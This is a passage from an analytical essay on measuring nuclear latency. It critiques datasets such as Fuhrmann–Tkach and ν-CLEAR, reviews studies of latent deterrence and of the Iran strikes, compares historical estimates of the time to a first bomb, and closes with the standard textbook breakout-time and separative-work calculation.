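Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge that some plants may still be secret. They argue that the press has a fairly good record of exposing them, and that any still hidden are probably recent and in countries already under suspicion, such as Iran. This is plausible but hard to test, because the 21 countries known to have built secret plants are those whose plants outsiders discovered. The search rules also make it easier to miss a secret plant than to list one that never existed. They exclude a real plant if only one source reports it, while five sources that describe a country as uninterested in enrichment may all miss the same hidden site.

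A plant that nobody abroad suspects cannot deter anyone, so leaving it out of a study of deterrence does little harm, unless rival governments know more than the press does. But an estimate of how soon a state could build a bomb could be badly wrong if it leaves out a hidden plant.

The dataset also has no column for capacity. The WISE list puts the capacity of Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta at 5,000 SWU a year, a thousandth of its figure for the Dutch plant at Almelo, but Pakistan has nuclear weapons and the Netherlands does not. Capacity also varies widely within the commercial class. Japan's plant at Rokkasho has a nominal capacity of about 1 million SWU a year, and Russia's largest, at Novouralsk, has 10 million.

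Adding the missing column for SWU capacity would not be easy. The WISE list has question marks for the capacities of Brazil's plant at Resende and one of North Korea's two enrichment sites. Its January 2026 edition still lists Natanz at 11,500 SWU a year, less than half of what Friess and colleagues give for November 2023. SWU also measures only enrichment, so the column would not cover reprocessing plants, whose output depends on how much used fuel they can handle and how much plutonium the fuel contains.

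The dataset also has no measure of how long a state would need to build a bomb. In a 2025 article for War on the Rocks, Fuhrmann wrote that having enrichment or reprocessing technology makes the time to a bomb relatively short, "perhaps just a few months". That may be true of Japan, though the dataset doesn't include the information needed to confirm it, but it cannot be true of every country on the lenient list. A laboratory that separated 100 grams of plutonium a year would need 80 years to accumulate 8 kg, the IAEA's significant quantity.

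The dates in the dataset show how long some plants took to build. Algeria's laboratory took six years from the start of construction to operation, Australia's first centrifuge plant took seven, and Pilcaniyeu took eight. In 2005, the Pacific Northwest laboratory studied how long states take to master these technologies. But a state with a working plant has already completed that work, and the time it still needs depends mainly on its capacity and its stock of material.

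## A statistical score of nuclear proficiency, and how findings depend on the measure

Fuhrmann and Tkach's data show which countries built ENR plants, but a study using the data still has to reduce each country to a yes or no, or to a count of plants. Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, instead estimate each country's "nuclear proficiency". Nobody can observe this directly, so they used a statistical model to infer it from the country's industries, reactors and plants, which are imperfect evidence of it, and published the estimates as a dataset.

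They object that adding up indicators treats each one as equally informative and every entry as correct.

*v_clear_df*, a copy of the dataset packaged for the programming language R, has 8,086 yearly country records and 16 yes-or-no indicators. Seven correspond to Jo and Gartzke's index of industrial capability. The others cover heavy-water reactors, other reactors, reprocessing, enrichment, submarines, nuclear tests, and whether a country explored, pursued or possessed nuclear weapons. Errors in the indicators matter. For example, the United States in 1943 has a yes for enrichment, reprocessing and pursuing weapons, but a no for nuclear engineering. Jo and Gartzke require a country to have run a research reactor for three years, which probably explains the no, because the world's first reactor started only in December 1942.

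### How the model scores a country

Smith and Spaniel use item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Getting a hard question right is better evidence of ability than getting an easy one right, and a question that strong and weak students answer equally well is no evidence of ability. In ν-CLEAR, countries are the students and nuclear activities are the questions.

The standard two-parameter version of the model gives the probability that country *i* has indicator *j*:

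P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j × (θ_i − b_j)))

Here θ_i is the country's hidden score. The difficulty b_j is the score at which a country has an even chance of having the indicator. The discrimination a_j sets how sharply that chance rises with the score. If a_j is zero, the chance is one half at every score, so the indicator provides no information about proficiency.

A computer estimates the scores, difficulties and discriminations together from the table of yes and no entries. An indicator gets a high discrimination if countries that have it also tend to have the other indicators that go with a high score, so no one has to specify in advance that enrichment matters more than steel.

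Alyssa Martinec's slides, which summarize the ν-CLEAR paper alongside Fuhrmann and Tkach, describe the ν-CLEAR method as Bayesian. It starts from an assumed spread of scores, updates this with the data, and produces a range of plausible scores for each country. She also reports that an activity can be a noisy indicator (a_j) regardless of how difficult it is (b_j).

### A small example

Suppose a researcher has three indicators for two countries. The values of a and b below are invented for illustration, but a real model would estimate them.

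| Indicator | Discrimination (a) | Difficulty (b) | Chance at score 0 | Chance at score 2 | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0.5 | −1 | 62% | 82% | Yes | No |
| Research reactor | 1 | 0 | 50% | 88% | Yes | Yes |
| Enrichment plant | 2 | 1.5 | 5% | 73% | No | Yes |

Both countries have two of the three indicators, so an additive index would rate them equally. The model instead calculates how probable each country's record would be at each possible score. At a score of 0, the probability of A's record (steel, a reactor, no enrichment) is 0.62 × 0.50 × 0.95, or about 0.30. The probability of B's record is 0.38 × 0.50 × 0.047, or about 0.009.

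The researcher also has to assume how common each score is before seeing the records, usually with a bell curve that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Under this curve, a score of 1 is about 0.61 times as common as a score of 0, and a score of 2 is about 0.14 times as common. Multiplying this weight by the probability of the record at that score shows how plausible each score is relative to the others.

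| Possible score | Weight before the evidence | Probability of A's record | Fit for A | Probability of B's record | Fit for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.053 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.016 |

Of these three scores, 0 fits country A best and 1 fits country B best. Repeating the calculation over the whole range and averaging gives A a score of about 0.3 and B about 1.1. Country B ranks higher because it has the indicator with the highest discrimination. In this version of the model, the ranking depends only on the sum of the discriminations of a country's indicators, which is 1.5 for A and 3 for B. The difficulties affect the two countries' scores but not their order. The model therefore still adds up indicators, but with weights estimated from the data.

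The estimates are uncertain because they rest on only three indicators. A 95 percent range runs from about −1.2 to 1.8 for A and from about −0.3 to 2.6 for B. The chance that B is more proficient than A is a little under 80 percent.

### What the score adds and what it lacks

An additive index doesn't show when two countries' scores may be too close to separate. With ν-CLEAR, a researcher can carry this uncertainty into later work, for example by drawing many plausible sets of scores from the model, running the same regression on each, and combining the results. A finding that holds only when every score is treated as exact will then have a wider margin of error. Smith and Spaniel used their scores to revisit existing results and show how researchers can account for measurement error. Correcting for the error doesn't always weaken a finding, because in the simplest case random error in a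 measure makes its effect look smaller than it is.

The score also separates countries that a yes-or-no rule groups together, and it has no fixed maximum like the seven points at which Colombia tied with Japan. But its gradations come only from combinations of the 16 indicators. A country gets the same entry for enrichment whether it has a laboratory or a plant the size of Almelo, and the indicators include neither centrifuge capacity nor uranium stockpiles.

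The score's zero point and the size of one point are conventions, as in the example, so a rise from 1 to 2 does not correspond to any number of months. Converting scores to months would require data on how long countries with different scores took to build a bomb, and only ten countries have built one.

Four of the indicators cover exploring, pursuing, testing and possessing nuclear weapons. Including them is reasonable for a measure of proficiency, since a country that has tested a bomb knows how to build one. But it makes the score less suitable as a measure of latency, which is the capacity to build weapons whether or not a government wants to. Two countries with identical plants would get different scores if only one had a weapons program.

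Martinec reports that reprocessing, power plants and weapons exploration were relatively noisy indicators in the model, meaning that they are only weakly informative about a country's overall score. Belgium and Japan, for instance, both reprocessed fuel without building weapons. The result for reprocessing is compatible with Sagan's view that any estimate of what a country could do soon should start with fissile material, because a country with a working reprocessing plant could still obtain plutonium much sooner than one with a similar score but no plant.

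She also lists two things that the model leaves out. It does not explicitly account for change over time, although a country's abilities are very similar from one year to the next. It also does not account for activities that depend on each other. A country that has tested a nuclear weapon must already have made fissile material, but the standard model treats the two as independent once the score is known. This tends to make the uncertainty ranges too narrow. The industrial indices, with their two tests for acid output, had a similar weakness.

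### Does latency deter attacks?

Fuhrmann and Tkach used their plant data to test whether countries are less likely to threaten or attack a latent state. Each observation is a pair of countries in one year between 1945 and 2000, with one as the potential attacker and the other as the potential target. The outcome is whether the potential attacker started a militarized dispute, meaning it was the first to threaten or use military force.

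They reproduced the results of a 2009 model by Gartzke and Jo of how nuclear weapons affect conflict, then added separate variables for whether the target and the attacker were latent under their lenient rule, which counts any working ENR plant. With the other variables held at their averages, a latent target was nearly 40 percent less likely to face a dispute. The result remained statistically significant when they accounted for active weapons programs, and a weapons program alone had no significant deterrent effect.

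The 40 percent is a relative reduction in a very small probability. *When personalism matters*, a 2024 article in *Cooperation and Conflict*, uses much of the same data and estimates that the probability of an average non-latent country starting a dispute with a given other country in a given year is about 0.00015, or one in 6,700. Most pairs of countries have little reason to fight, so the average describes pairs like Peru and Japan better than pairs like Israel and Iran.

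Fuhrmann and Tkach call their findings "far from definitive" and accept that the correlation they show may not be causal. Countries that build ENR plants differ from other countries in ways that could affect how often they face attack. For example, West Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all had American protection. The model's alliance variable records whether the two countries in a pair are allied with each other, not whether the United States would defend the target.

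The statistical test may also make the result look more certain than it is. Fuhrmann and Tkach adjusted their margins of error for repeated observations of the same pair. But Japan, for example, appears as a target in a separate pair with every other country, and those pairs are not independent because they all depend on whether Japan is latent. Only about 20 countries without nuclear weapons ever had an ENR plant, so the data contain far fewer separate cases of latency than rows.

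*When personalism matters* partly addresses differences between countries. Besides its main models, it reports stricter versions with a fixed effect for each pair of countries. These compare a pair with itself in different years, which removes the influence of anything about the two countries that does not change. Latent targets still faced fewer disputes in these versions. This helps to rule out explanations such as geography, but not an alliance or a change of government that came at about the same time as a country's first plant.

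Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark reached a different conclusion in 2017, finding no evidence that latency deterred violent disputes. They also found that latent states were more likely to face American sanctions. The results on disputes may differ because Fuhrmann and Tkach also count threats and shows of force, and latency may discourage minor confrontations more than serious attacks. But the studies differ in other ways, including research design, so comparing them can't settle this.

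The choice of measure also affects the result. Under Fuhrmann and Tkach's rule, a country counts as non-latent before its first ENR plant starts up, and a reactor is not an ENR plant. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 to prevent those countries from getting the bomb. Such an attack on a country with no working ENR plant makes non-latent countries look less safe, although nuclear ambitions provoked it. A measure that included reactors could produce a different result.

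Researchers also disagree about whether latent states start more disputes themselves. Fuhrmann and Tkach first found that latent states were 77 percent more likely to do so, but the effect was no longer significant once they accounted for weapons programs. *When personalism matters* reports an increase of about 40 percent, from 0.00015 to 0.00021, after accounting for those programs. Both studies use the same latency data, so the disagreement comes from the statistical model rather than the measure.

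The increase is concentrated in personalist dictatorships, where few people can restrain the ruler. The evidence is limited, because the effect is statistically significant only among strongly personalist regimes, and only at the loose 10 percent level. These regimes were also more likely to operate ENR plants, with a predicted probability of 9.9 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for other regimes. A simple comparison between latent and non-latent states therefore partly compares different kinds of government.

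### Weapons programs and American cooperation

The link that Jo and Gartzke found between capability and weapons programs may come partly from how they coded reactor purchases. Plant data would not remove this problem. Most of the countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data built at least one plant with a military purpose, so many of them may have decided to seek weapons before they acquired latency.

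ν-CLEAR would make the problem worse if a researcher used it without changes, because pursuing weapons is one of its 16 indicators. A country's score rises when it starts a program, so the score would appear to predict programs even if technical ability had no influence on them. Anyone who wanted to repeat Jo and Gartzke's test with ν-CLEAR would first have to remove the four weapons indicators and estimate the scores again. Even then, a plant that a government built for its weapons program would count as a cause of the program unless the researcher used only scores from earlier years.

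Research on American cooperation shows more clearly why the measure matters. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022), in *Atomic Ambiguity*, used event data, which record individual diplomatic and military actions, to study whether the United States makes more cooperative overtures to latent states. It made more to countries with openly acknowledged laboratory-scale ENR plants and fewer to countries that tried to keep laboratory or pilot plants secret.

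A yes-or-no measure of latency would combine these two groups, and their opposite effects could cancel out. A rule that ignored laboratory plants would remove the group with the positive result. Neither Jo and Gartzke's index nor ν-CLEAR records whether a plant was secret, so a study using either could not have found the difference.

To explain the pattern, Mattiacci and colleagues argue that a small, open plant leaves Washington unsure whether a country wants electricity or weapons, which gives Washington a reason to offer cooperation that might keep the country from building a bomb. The result fits this explanation, but it could also arise if countries on good terms with the United States were more willing to be open about their plants.

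The result for secret plants is harder to interpret, because a plant that American officials did not know about could not have influenced their behavior. Either US intelligence agencies had found the plants, or the governments that hid them already had poor relations with Washington for other reasons. A researcher could separate these explanations by checking whether American overtures fell when a plant was built or when the United States discovered it.

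### The attacks on Iran

In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann describes three ways that a country without nuclear weapons can use its latency to discourage an attack. It can threaten to build a bomb in response, threaten to build one and use it later, or leave its enemies unsure whether it already has one. He adds that deterrence of any kind requires an assurance as well as a threat, because an enemy has no reason to hold back if it expects to face a nuclear-armed opponent anyway.

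*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability*, by Eric Brewer, a former counterproliferation official at the US National Security Council, examines Iran's threats to build a bomb from the Hamas attack of October 2023 to early 2025. Brewer finds that the threats had some success at first. In November 2023 and March 2024, the United States declined to censure Iran at the IAEA's Board of Governors and persuaded its European partners to do the same. It did so partly because it was concerned that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear program, and partly because it was trying to prevent a regional war.

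In April 2024, Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria, and Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. The Iranian general responsible for protecting nuclear sites then warned that an Israeli attack on them could make Iran reconsider its nuclear doctrine. Israel responded with a limited strike on air defenses near a nuclear site. In October 2024, it carried out much larger strikes on Iran's missile production and air defenses but did not hit its enrichment plants.

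Brewer thinks American pressure explains this restraint better than deterrence does, because Israel attacked the enrichment plants in June 2025, when a different US administration was willing to let it. He also notes that Iranian officials made fewer nuclear threats in late 2024, when the danger of an attack was greater than in April. He infers that they had come to see the threats as an invitation to attack. A more moderate president had also taken office that summer, which may explain part of the change in tone.

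Brewer argues that Iran should have been a favorable case for Fuhrmann's theory because it met the theory's conditions. Iran could make fissile material, it had a great deal at stake, and its program was not clearly aimed at building weapons, since American and Israeli intelligence agencies judged that its supreme leader had not ordered a bomb. But he adds that Iran was also secretly working on skills needed for a weapon, and at that point Israel may have cared little about the difference between preparing for a bomb and building one.

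Whether Iran counts against the theory depends on how Fuhrmann words the condition about intent. Fuhrmann's August 2026 wording requires a country to be able to reassure others that it is not bent on arming. Iran clearly failed to reassure Israel. But if an attack is the only sign that reassurance failed, no attack could ever count against the theory. A fair test would need to judge how reassured a rival is before anyone knows whether it will attack, for example from the rival's intelligence assessments.

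An earlier version of Fuhrmann's argument, from 2017, has a condition that is easier to check. As *When personalism matters* describes it, the attacker must believe that an attack would not make the target less likely to get the bomb. Israel does not seem to have believed this about Iran. Brewer suggests that Israel's intelligence made it confident that it would detect an attempt to build a weapon and could strike before Iran finished. Israel had also badly weakened Iran's air defenses and Iran's allies in Lebanon, which made attacking less risky.

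The 40 percent result is an average for all latent states from 1945 to 2000, so Iran's experience does not refute it, but it does suggest that the result may differ between levels of latency. Brewer cites Tristan Volpe, a political scientist who argues that countries are best placed to extract concessions when they can make fissile material but are not so advanced that their promises to stop short of a bomb lose credibility. If deterrence works in a similar way, moderate latency may make a country safer while high latency provokes an attack. Fuhrmann and Tkach's yes-or-no variable cannot detect such a pattern because it puts the Netherlands in the same group as a country close to a bomb. A graded measure could, if it did not use weapons activity to decide which countries were close to a bomb.

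The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is weaker evidence about latency than the attack of June 2025. The June strikes had already removed Iran's option of producing a bomb quickly, and Brewer describes the 2026 attack as an attempt to topple the government and destroy its conventional forces. Before the June strikes, Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium quickly and still could not deter Israel. It would have needed to turn that uranium into a usable weapon before its enemies could stop it, so its threat depended on the time to a finished bomb as well as on its breakout time.

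## Estimating the whole time from a decision to a first bomb

Analysts have also tried to estimate the time from a government's decision to build a weapon until the weapon is finished. Some sort countries by the nuclear facilities they already have. Some list every task in a weapons project and calculate the shortest possible schedule, and others average the time past programs took.

### Sorting countries by what they already have

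In 1977, a team under the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter published *Swords from Plowshares*, a book on the military potential of civilian nuclear energy. According to Sagan's summary, the team sorted countries without nuclear weapons into three classes.

| What the country had in 1977 | Countries | Work remaining | Time to a first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to fissile material | Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Sweden | Convert the material to metal, design the weapon, build it, test it | 1 year |
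| A research or power reactor, with plutonium only inside its fuel | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Mexico, Norway, Pakistan, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland | The same four steps, plus a reprocessing plant | 4 years |
| No nuclear facilities | All others | A reactor and a reprocessing plant, then the same four steps | 6 years or more |

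The team got one year by assuming that a country would work on all four steps at once. For countries that had only a reactor, it allowed four years to build a reprocessing plant and assumed that the weapon work would add nothing to the total because it would happen at the same time. But a country can't make plutonium metal before its plant has separated any plutonium, and Sagan notes that the team never explained how to get around this. If all the weapon work had to wait for the plant, the total would be five years. Some of the work could start early, so the team's figures imply a total between four and five years.

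The classification also depends on knowing what each country has. Most historians believe that Israel had nuclear weapons well before 1977, yet the table puts it four years away from a first weapon. Of the nine countries in the one-year class, only South Africa went on to build weapons. The other eight never finished a weapons program that could have tested the one-year estimate, so this doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

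Wohlstetter's team called its figures "engineering estimates based on American experience" and warned that they were rough. Sagan objects mainly to using the American experience as a template, because doing so implies that every country would follow the same technical path as the United States, with equally competent organizations and the urgency of the Second World War and the Cold War. The team also assumed that once a government decided to build a bomb, its officials would agree on the goal and nobody at home or abroad would obstruct the work.

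Sagan thinks the six-year estimate for countries starting from nothing is especially low, because it seems to assume that other countries would keep selling reprocessing technology freely. Such sales became harder, which he attributes partly to the book. It warned that countries were "nearing the bomb without breaking promises not to make it", and it influenced later American policy against proliferation. He calls the warning "a kind of self-denying prophecy". If the book helped to tighten the controls that slowed later programs, their slower progress is weak evidence of how accurate its estimates were in 1977.

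### Critical-path scheduling

A more detailed method treats the bomb as an industrial project and uses engineers' planning tools, such as critical-path scheduling. The planner lists the tasks, estimates how long each will take, and notes which must wait for others. A task's earliest finish date is the date when the last of the tasks it waits for finishes, plus its own duration.

Suppose a company wants to open a small factory, and that opening depends on four tasks.

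| Task | Duration | Must wait for | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Put up the building | 30 weeks | Nothing | Week 30 |
| B. Order and receive the machines | 20 weeks | Nothing | Week 20 |
| C. Install the machines | 10 weeks | A and B | Week 40 |
| D. Train the staff | 12 weeks | Nothing | Week 12 |

The durations add up to 72 weeks, but the factory can open in week 40 because the company can work on A, B and D at the same time. The opening date depends only on the longest chain of tasks, which planners call the critical path. Here it is the building followed by the installation. If the building is a week late, the opening is a week late. The machines could arrive ten weeks late without delaying the opening, and planners call this spare time slack.

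Spending more money brings the opening forward only if it shortens the critical path. Halving the training time would not change the opening date. Halving the construction time from 30 weeks to 15 would save only 10 weeks, because the company would then be waiting for the machines. Even if it bought a finished building on the first day, it could not open before week 30.

Schedules like this also tend to be too short when durations are uncertain. Suppose the building and the machines each take either 20 or 30 weeks, with equal and independent chances. Installation can begin in week 20 only if both are ready by then, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it begins in week 30, so the average start is week 27.5. A planner who used the average duration of each task would expect installation to begin in week 25. A project with many parallel chains has many points at which one late task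 can delay the rest.

### Harney's schedule for a uranium bomb

Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, applied project-management methods of this kind to a state that starts with uranium concentrate and wants a small batch of uranium weapons. Their 196 tasks cover making the gas for an enrichment plant, enriching it, turning the enriched uranium into metal, and designing and building the weapons. They calculated the raw materials needed from physics and chemistry, then estimated the time, labor, energy and money for each task at a normal pace and at an expedited one. The state in their model can also choose a faster production technology by using more of its scarce resources.

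They estimated that six weapons would take at least 338 weeks at a normal pace and 260 in a crash program, so extra resources shorten the project by less than a quarter. As in the factory example, extra effort on tasks with slack doesn't shorten the project, and shortening one chain of tasks helps only until another becomes the longest.

Harney and colleagues also considered a state, based on Iran, that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a prototype enrichment plant already in place. Sagan reports that it would still need 216 weeks, or about four years, to produce its first weapon. A prototype shows that the machines work, but the state still needs a plant large enough to make bomb quantities. If the 216 weeks also assumes a crash pace, it is only 44 weeks shorter than the 260 weeks for a state without a prototype. The prototype may shorten the time by even less, because the 260-week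 figure is for six weapons rather than one.

The 216-week schedule is much longer than the one-week breakout time that American officials estimated for Iran in 2022, partly because Iran had already completed much of that schedule. It had full-scale enrichment plants and a large stock of partly enriched uranium. Breakout time also excludes the weapon work. Harney and colleagues examined how the schedule changes when a state can skip steps, for instance by acquiring stolen highly enriched uranium metal, which would remove the need for enrichment.

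Sagan finds errors in both directions and considers it hard to tell which are larger. Harney and colleagues based their durations on American experience, and a new program may be less competent than they assumed, which would make their estimate too short. But they also assumed the careful testing, strict safety and high reliability of later American programs, which would make the estimate too long. They allowed 40 weeks to finalize the design, for example, and 24 weeks to build a mock-up to check that the weapon was compatible with its delivery vehicle. A government that wanted one crude device quickly could shorten or skip these tasks, and one that had obtained a design from the Khan network would have less design work to do.

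A government that skipped both tasks would not necessarily save 64 weeks, because the tasks may overlap with each other or with a longer chain such as enrichment. The saving depends on which tasks are on the critical path, which can't be determined from Sagan's criticism without rerunning the model.

His remaining objection is more serious for anyone who uses the estimate to measure warning time. Harney and colleagues assumed that the state had not secretly completed the weapon work in advance. If it had, the visible part of the project could be much shorter than 260 weeks. Their schedule is most useful for showing how much work a careful state would face if it began with raw uranium. Sagan suggests that using it to estimate how long other governments would have to react could be wishful thinking.

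### Averaging what past programs took

An estimate based on many countries' programs depends less on American experience. *Nuclear Proliferation Technology Trends Analysis* (Zentner, Coles and Talbert, 2005), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report for the US Department of Energy, collects the history of ten ways of making fissile material. Its results for five of them are below.

| Technology | Countries interested | Countries that succeeded | Average time to demonstrate it | Average time to significant quantities |
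|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuges | 18 | 7 | 8 years | 14 years |
| Electromagnetic separation (sorting uranium isotopes with magnets) | 11 | 1 | 2 years | 3 years |
| Aerodynamic separation (sorting them in a fast, curving gas flow) | 3 | 1 | 7 years | 18 years |
| Graphite-moderated reactors | 6 | 6 | 1 year | 2–11 years |
| Reprocessing | 19 | 13 | 6 years | 10 years |

A country counts as successful if it made more than gram quantities of material. The 14 years for centrifuges include the eight years to a pilot plant. These times cover only the material, so an estimate of the time to a finished bomb would have to add time for any weapon work that a country could not do while making the material.

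Electromagnetic separation seems the quickest way to enrich uranium, but Zentner and colleagues attribute its short times, and those of the reactors, to expensive wartime programs with very large staffs. The three-year average for electromagnetic separation is based on only one successful country, the United States, so it reflects the Manhattan Project more than what another state could expect.

The averages also hide large differences within a single country. India designed its first reprocessing plant, at Trombay, and had it running in six years, with American training and with equipment it could still buy in the United States and Europe. It built its second plant, at Tarapur, without outside help, and that plant took nearly 17 years to work properly. With that experience, India built and started a third, at Kalpakkam, in under three years. The average for the three is a little under nine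 years, which is not close to the time any of them took.

Sagan praises the laboratory's researchers for studying failed and abandoned programs as well as successful ones, but an average time to production can include only countries that reached production. Eleven of the 18 countries interested in centrifuges did not. The 14-year average therefore covers only the countries that succeeded, and a country starting out might never do so. Some of the 11 may have lost interest or found it cheaper to buy enriched uranium, so they can't all count as technical failures. It is also hard to explain why the summary table gives chemical separation, another enrichment method, an average of 11 years to significant quantities when it lists no country as having succeeded with it.

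Sagan mainly criticizes the averages for leaving out history. Governments tightened export controls over the decades, so a program that starts late faces obstacles that earlier ones did not. The criticism applies to the report's conclusions but is not entirely fair to its chapter on reprocessing, where Zentner and colleagues explain that international agreements have restricted sales of equipment for separating plutonium since the mid-1970s. They estimate that a small or medium plant would take at least six years or so if a country could buy the equipment, and call ten years "very optimistic" for a newcomer under present controls. Yet their summary table gives ten years as the average, and they conclude that the times are "representative of current development efforts". A reader who used only the table would therefore rely on a figure that Zentner and colleagues considered too short for a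 new program.

Their six-year minimum also casts doubt on Wohlstetter's four years for a reprocessing plant. American workers built the first large one, at Hanford in Washington State, in about 15 months in 1943 and 1944, so an estimate based on American experience can be too low. However, the Wohlstetter team may have had in mind a smaller, cruder plant, which could take less time to build.

Historical averages also can't separate slow engineering from a lack of urgency. Homi Bhabha, who ran India's nuclear program, said before his death in early 1966 that India could make a bomb in 18 months. India set off its first nuclear explosion in May 1974. The gap doesn't prove that Bhabha was wrong, because Indian leaders spent much of that time debating whether to build a bomb. Sagan warns against assuming that all the governments that got the bomb were in the same hurry, since some ran crash programs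 in wartime and others slowly developed the option to build one in peacetime. He also objects to treating the fastest program on record as the worst case, because the record mixes advanced industrial countries with much poorer ones.

### Japan's six months and its three to five years

Estimates for Japan differ by as much as a factor of ten, although its technology is well known. Arms Control Wonk's *How long would it take Japan?* (2006), a post on a nuclear policy blog, gives about six months as the common wisdom. Arms Control Wonk (2007) traced this figure to the mid-1970s, when a careful study by John Endicott had suggested a much longer time. Halloran, one of the writers the blog discusses, mentioned six months only in passing while arguing that Japan had the capability but not the desire. The estimate spread without a clear account of what Japan would have at the end of the six months.

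The longer estimate of three to five years became public in December 2006, when the conservative newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published what it said were the main points of the government study. According to AFP's *Japan Needs Three To Five Years To Build Nukes* (2006), the experts put the cost at 200 to 300 billion yen (then $1.7 to 2.5 billion) and thought the prototype alone would take hundreds of engineers. The Jerusalem Post's *Japan looked into developing nuclear warhead* adds that they thought it impossible to build a weapon within a year or two.

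The points the newspaper printed, which appear in Arms Control Wonk's *The Sankei Article on Japanese Nukes* (2006), help explain the longer estimate. The experts thought it unrealistic to expand Japan's enrichment plant, and they ruled out plutonium from the used fuel of its ordinary power reactors. They thought the quickest route was to extract plutonium from a graphite-moderated reactor. Sagan describes the reactor as a breeder, which produces more fissile material than it uses. Japan had closed its only graphite-moderated power reactor in 1998, so on either account it would need to build a new one.

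The study therefore differs from the six-month estimate in its starting point as well as its end point. If Japan used the plutonium it had already separated from power-reactor fuel, the schedule wouldn't need to include a new reactor. The *Sankei* summary doesn't explain why the experts ruled this out, but they may have wanted purer plutonium for a small missile warhead. Wohlstetter's team started from the material Japan had and ended with a first test, so its estimate of one year and the study's estimate of three to five years could both be right.

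It is uncertain how much weight the reported study deserves. The government's spokesman, Yasuhisa Shiozaki, denied that the document existed, and the study contradicted official statements that Japan could develop nuclear weapons quickly but chose not to. Arms Control Wonk (2006) found the study's estimate broadly consistent with others. Sagan dates the study to after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, but AFP reports that the experts finished it in September. If so, the test could not have prompted it.

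The length of the schedule also affects whether a government can carry out its decision. Sagan points out that a leader who favors nuclear weapons but holds power only briefly is more likely to get them if the country is already close to building them. A Japanese prime minister could perhaps complete a six-month project, but a five-year one would probably have to survive a change of leader. Japan has not started a weapons program so far, and Ifri (2026), a French institute of international relations, describes its rejection of one as a deliberate choice that the country has reaffirmed since the 1960s. Japan's public debate is widening to include nuclear sharing and whether to allow nuclear weapons onto its territory. Neither would require Japan to build a bomb, so estimates of how long that would take have little bearing on them.

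The estimate for Iran depends just as much on the end point. In *Going for the Bomb*, written when Iran's enrichment plants were still under inspection, David Albright estimated that a crash program could produce a crude device in six months or less, though it probably could not go on a ballistic missile. Rebuilding the production complex that Iran had once planned, which was meant to make several missile warheads a year, would take about two years. Albright assumes that the crash program would benefit from Iran's earlier weapons work, which the American research group he heads, the Institute for Science and International Security, has studied in detail.

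Albright also shows that Iran could leave enrichment until about two months before the end of a six-month project, because enrichment would take much less time than the weapon work. Inspectors would probably notice uranium leaving their supervision, but by then two-thirds of the project would be over. The faster a country can enrich its uranium, the longer it can wait before taking the step that inspectors are best placed to see.

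## How breakout time is calculated for an enrichment program

How quickly a country can enrich uranium depends on how much separative work the uranium needs and how much work the country's centrifuges can do in a year. Breakout time is the first quantity divided by the second:

breakout time = separative work needed (SWU) / plant output (SWU per year)

A plant's output is the number of centrifuges multiplied by the yearly output of each. The work needed depends on how much enriched uranium the country wants and on the share of uranium-235 in the material entering and leaving the plant. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the calculation stops when the country has enough uranium hexafluoride gas for one bomb.

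### The mass balance

An enrichment plant divides its feed, the uranium that goes in, into an enriched product and tails, the depleted uranium left over. No uranium disappears along the way, so the masses must balance, both for uranium as a whole and for uranium-235 alone. If F, P and T are the masses of feed, product and tails, and x_F, x_P and x_T are their uranium-235 shares, then:

F = P + T

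x_F × F = x_P × P + x_T × T

Combining the two equations gives the feed needed for a given amount of product:

F = P × (x_P − x_T) / (x_F − x_T)

At 90 percent enrichment, a significant quantity is 25 / 0.9, or about 27.8 kg of uranium. If the feed is natural uranium, at 0.711 percent U-235, and the tails contain 0.3 percent, each kilogram of product needs 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218 kg of feed. The plant has to take in about 6,060 kg of natural uranium, and all but 28 kg of it ends up as tails.

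The operator can choose a different tails level. With lower tails, the plant extracts more of the uranium-235 from each kilogram of feed but has to do more work.

### The value function

A single centrifuge changes the uranium-235 share only slightly, so operators connect many of them in cascades. The change is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share in the gas entering the machine, so it is largest at 50 percent and very small at the 0.7 percent of natural uranium. A useful unit of work must account for this, so that a given centrifuge does the same number of units a year whatever the enrichment of the gas.

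Physicists achieve this by assigning a "value" V(x) to each kilogram of uranium and defining separative work as the total value that the plant adds. The value gained in one small separation is proportional to the curvature of V (its second derivative) multiplied by the square of the change in x. For the gain to be the same at every enrichment, the curvature has to be 1 / [x(1 − x)]². The standard function with that property is:

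V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The value is zero at 50 percent and rises in both directions, because both very rich and very depleted uranium are far from an even mixture. Separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

separative work = P × V(x_P) + T × V(x_T) − F × V(x_F)

V has no unit, so the result is in kilograms, and one SWU is one kilogram of separative work.

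| Uranium-235 share | 0.3% | 0.711% | 20% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(x) | 5.771 | 4.869 | 0.832 | 0.081 | 1.758 |

### One bomb's worth from two feeds

For natural uranium feed and 0.3 percent tails, the product contributes 27.8 × 1.758, or 49. The tails contribute about 34,828 and the feed subtracts about 29,517, which leaves 5,360 SWU. This is a small difference between two large numbers, so rounding matters. Using 4.9 instead of 4.869 for the value of natural uranium would lower the result by almost 190 SWU.

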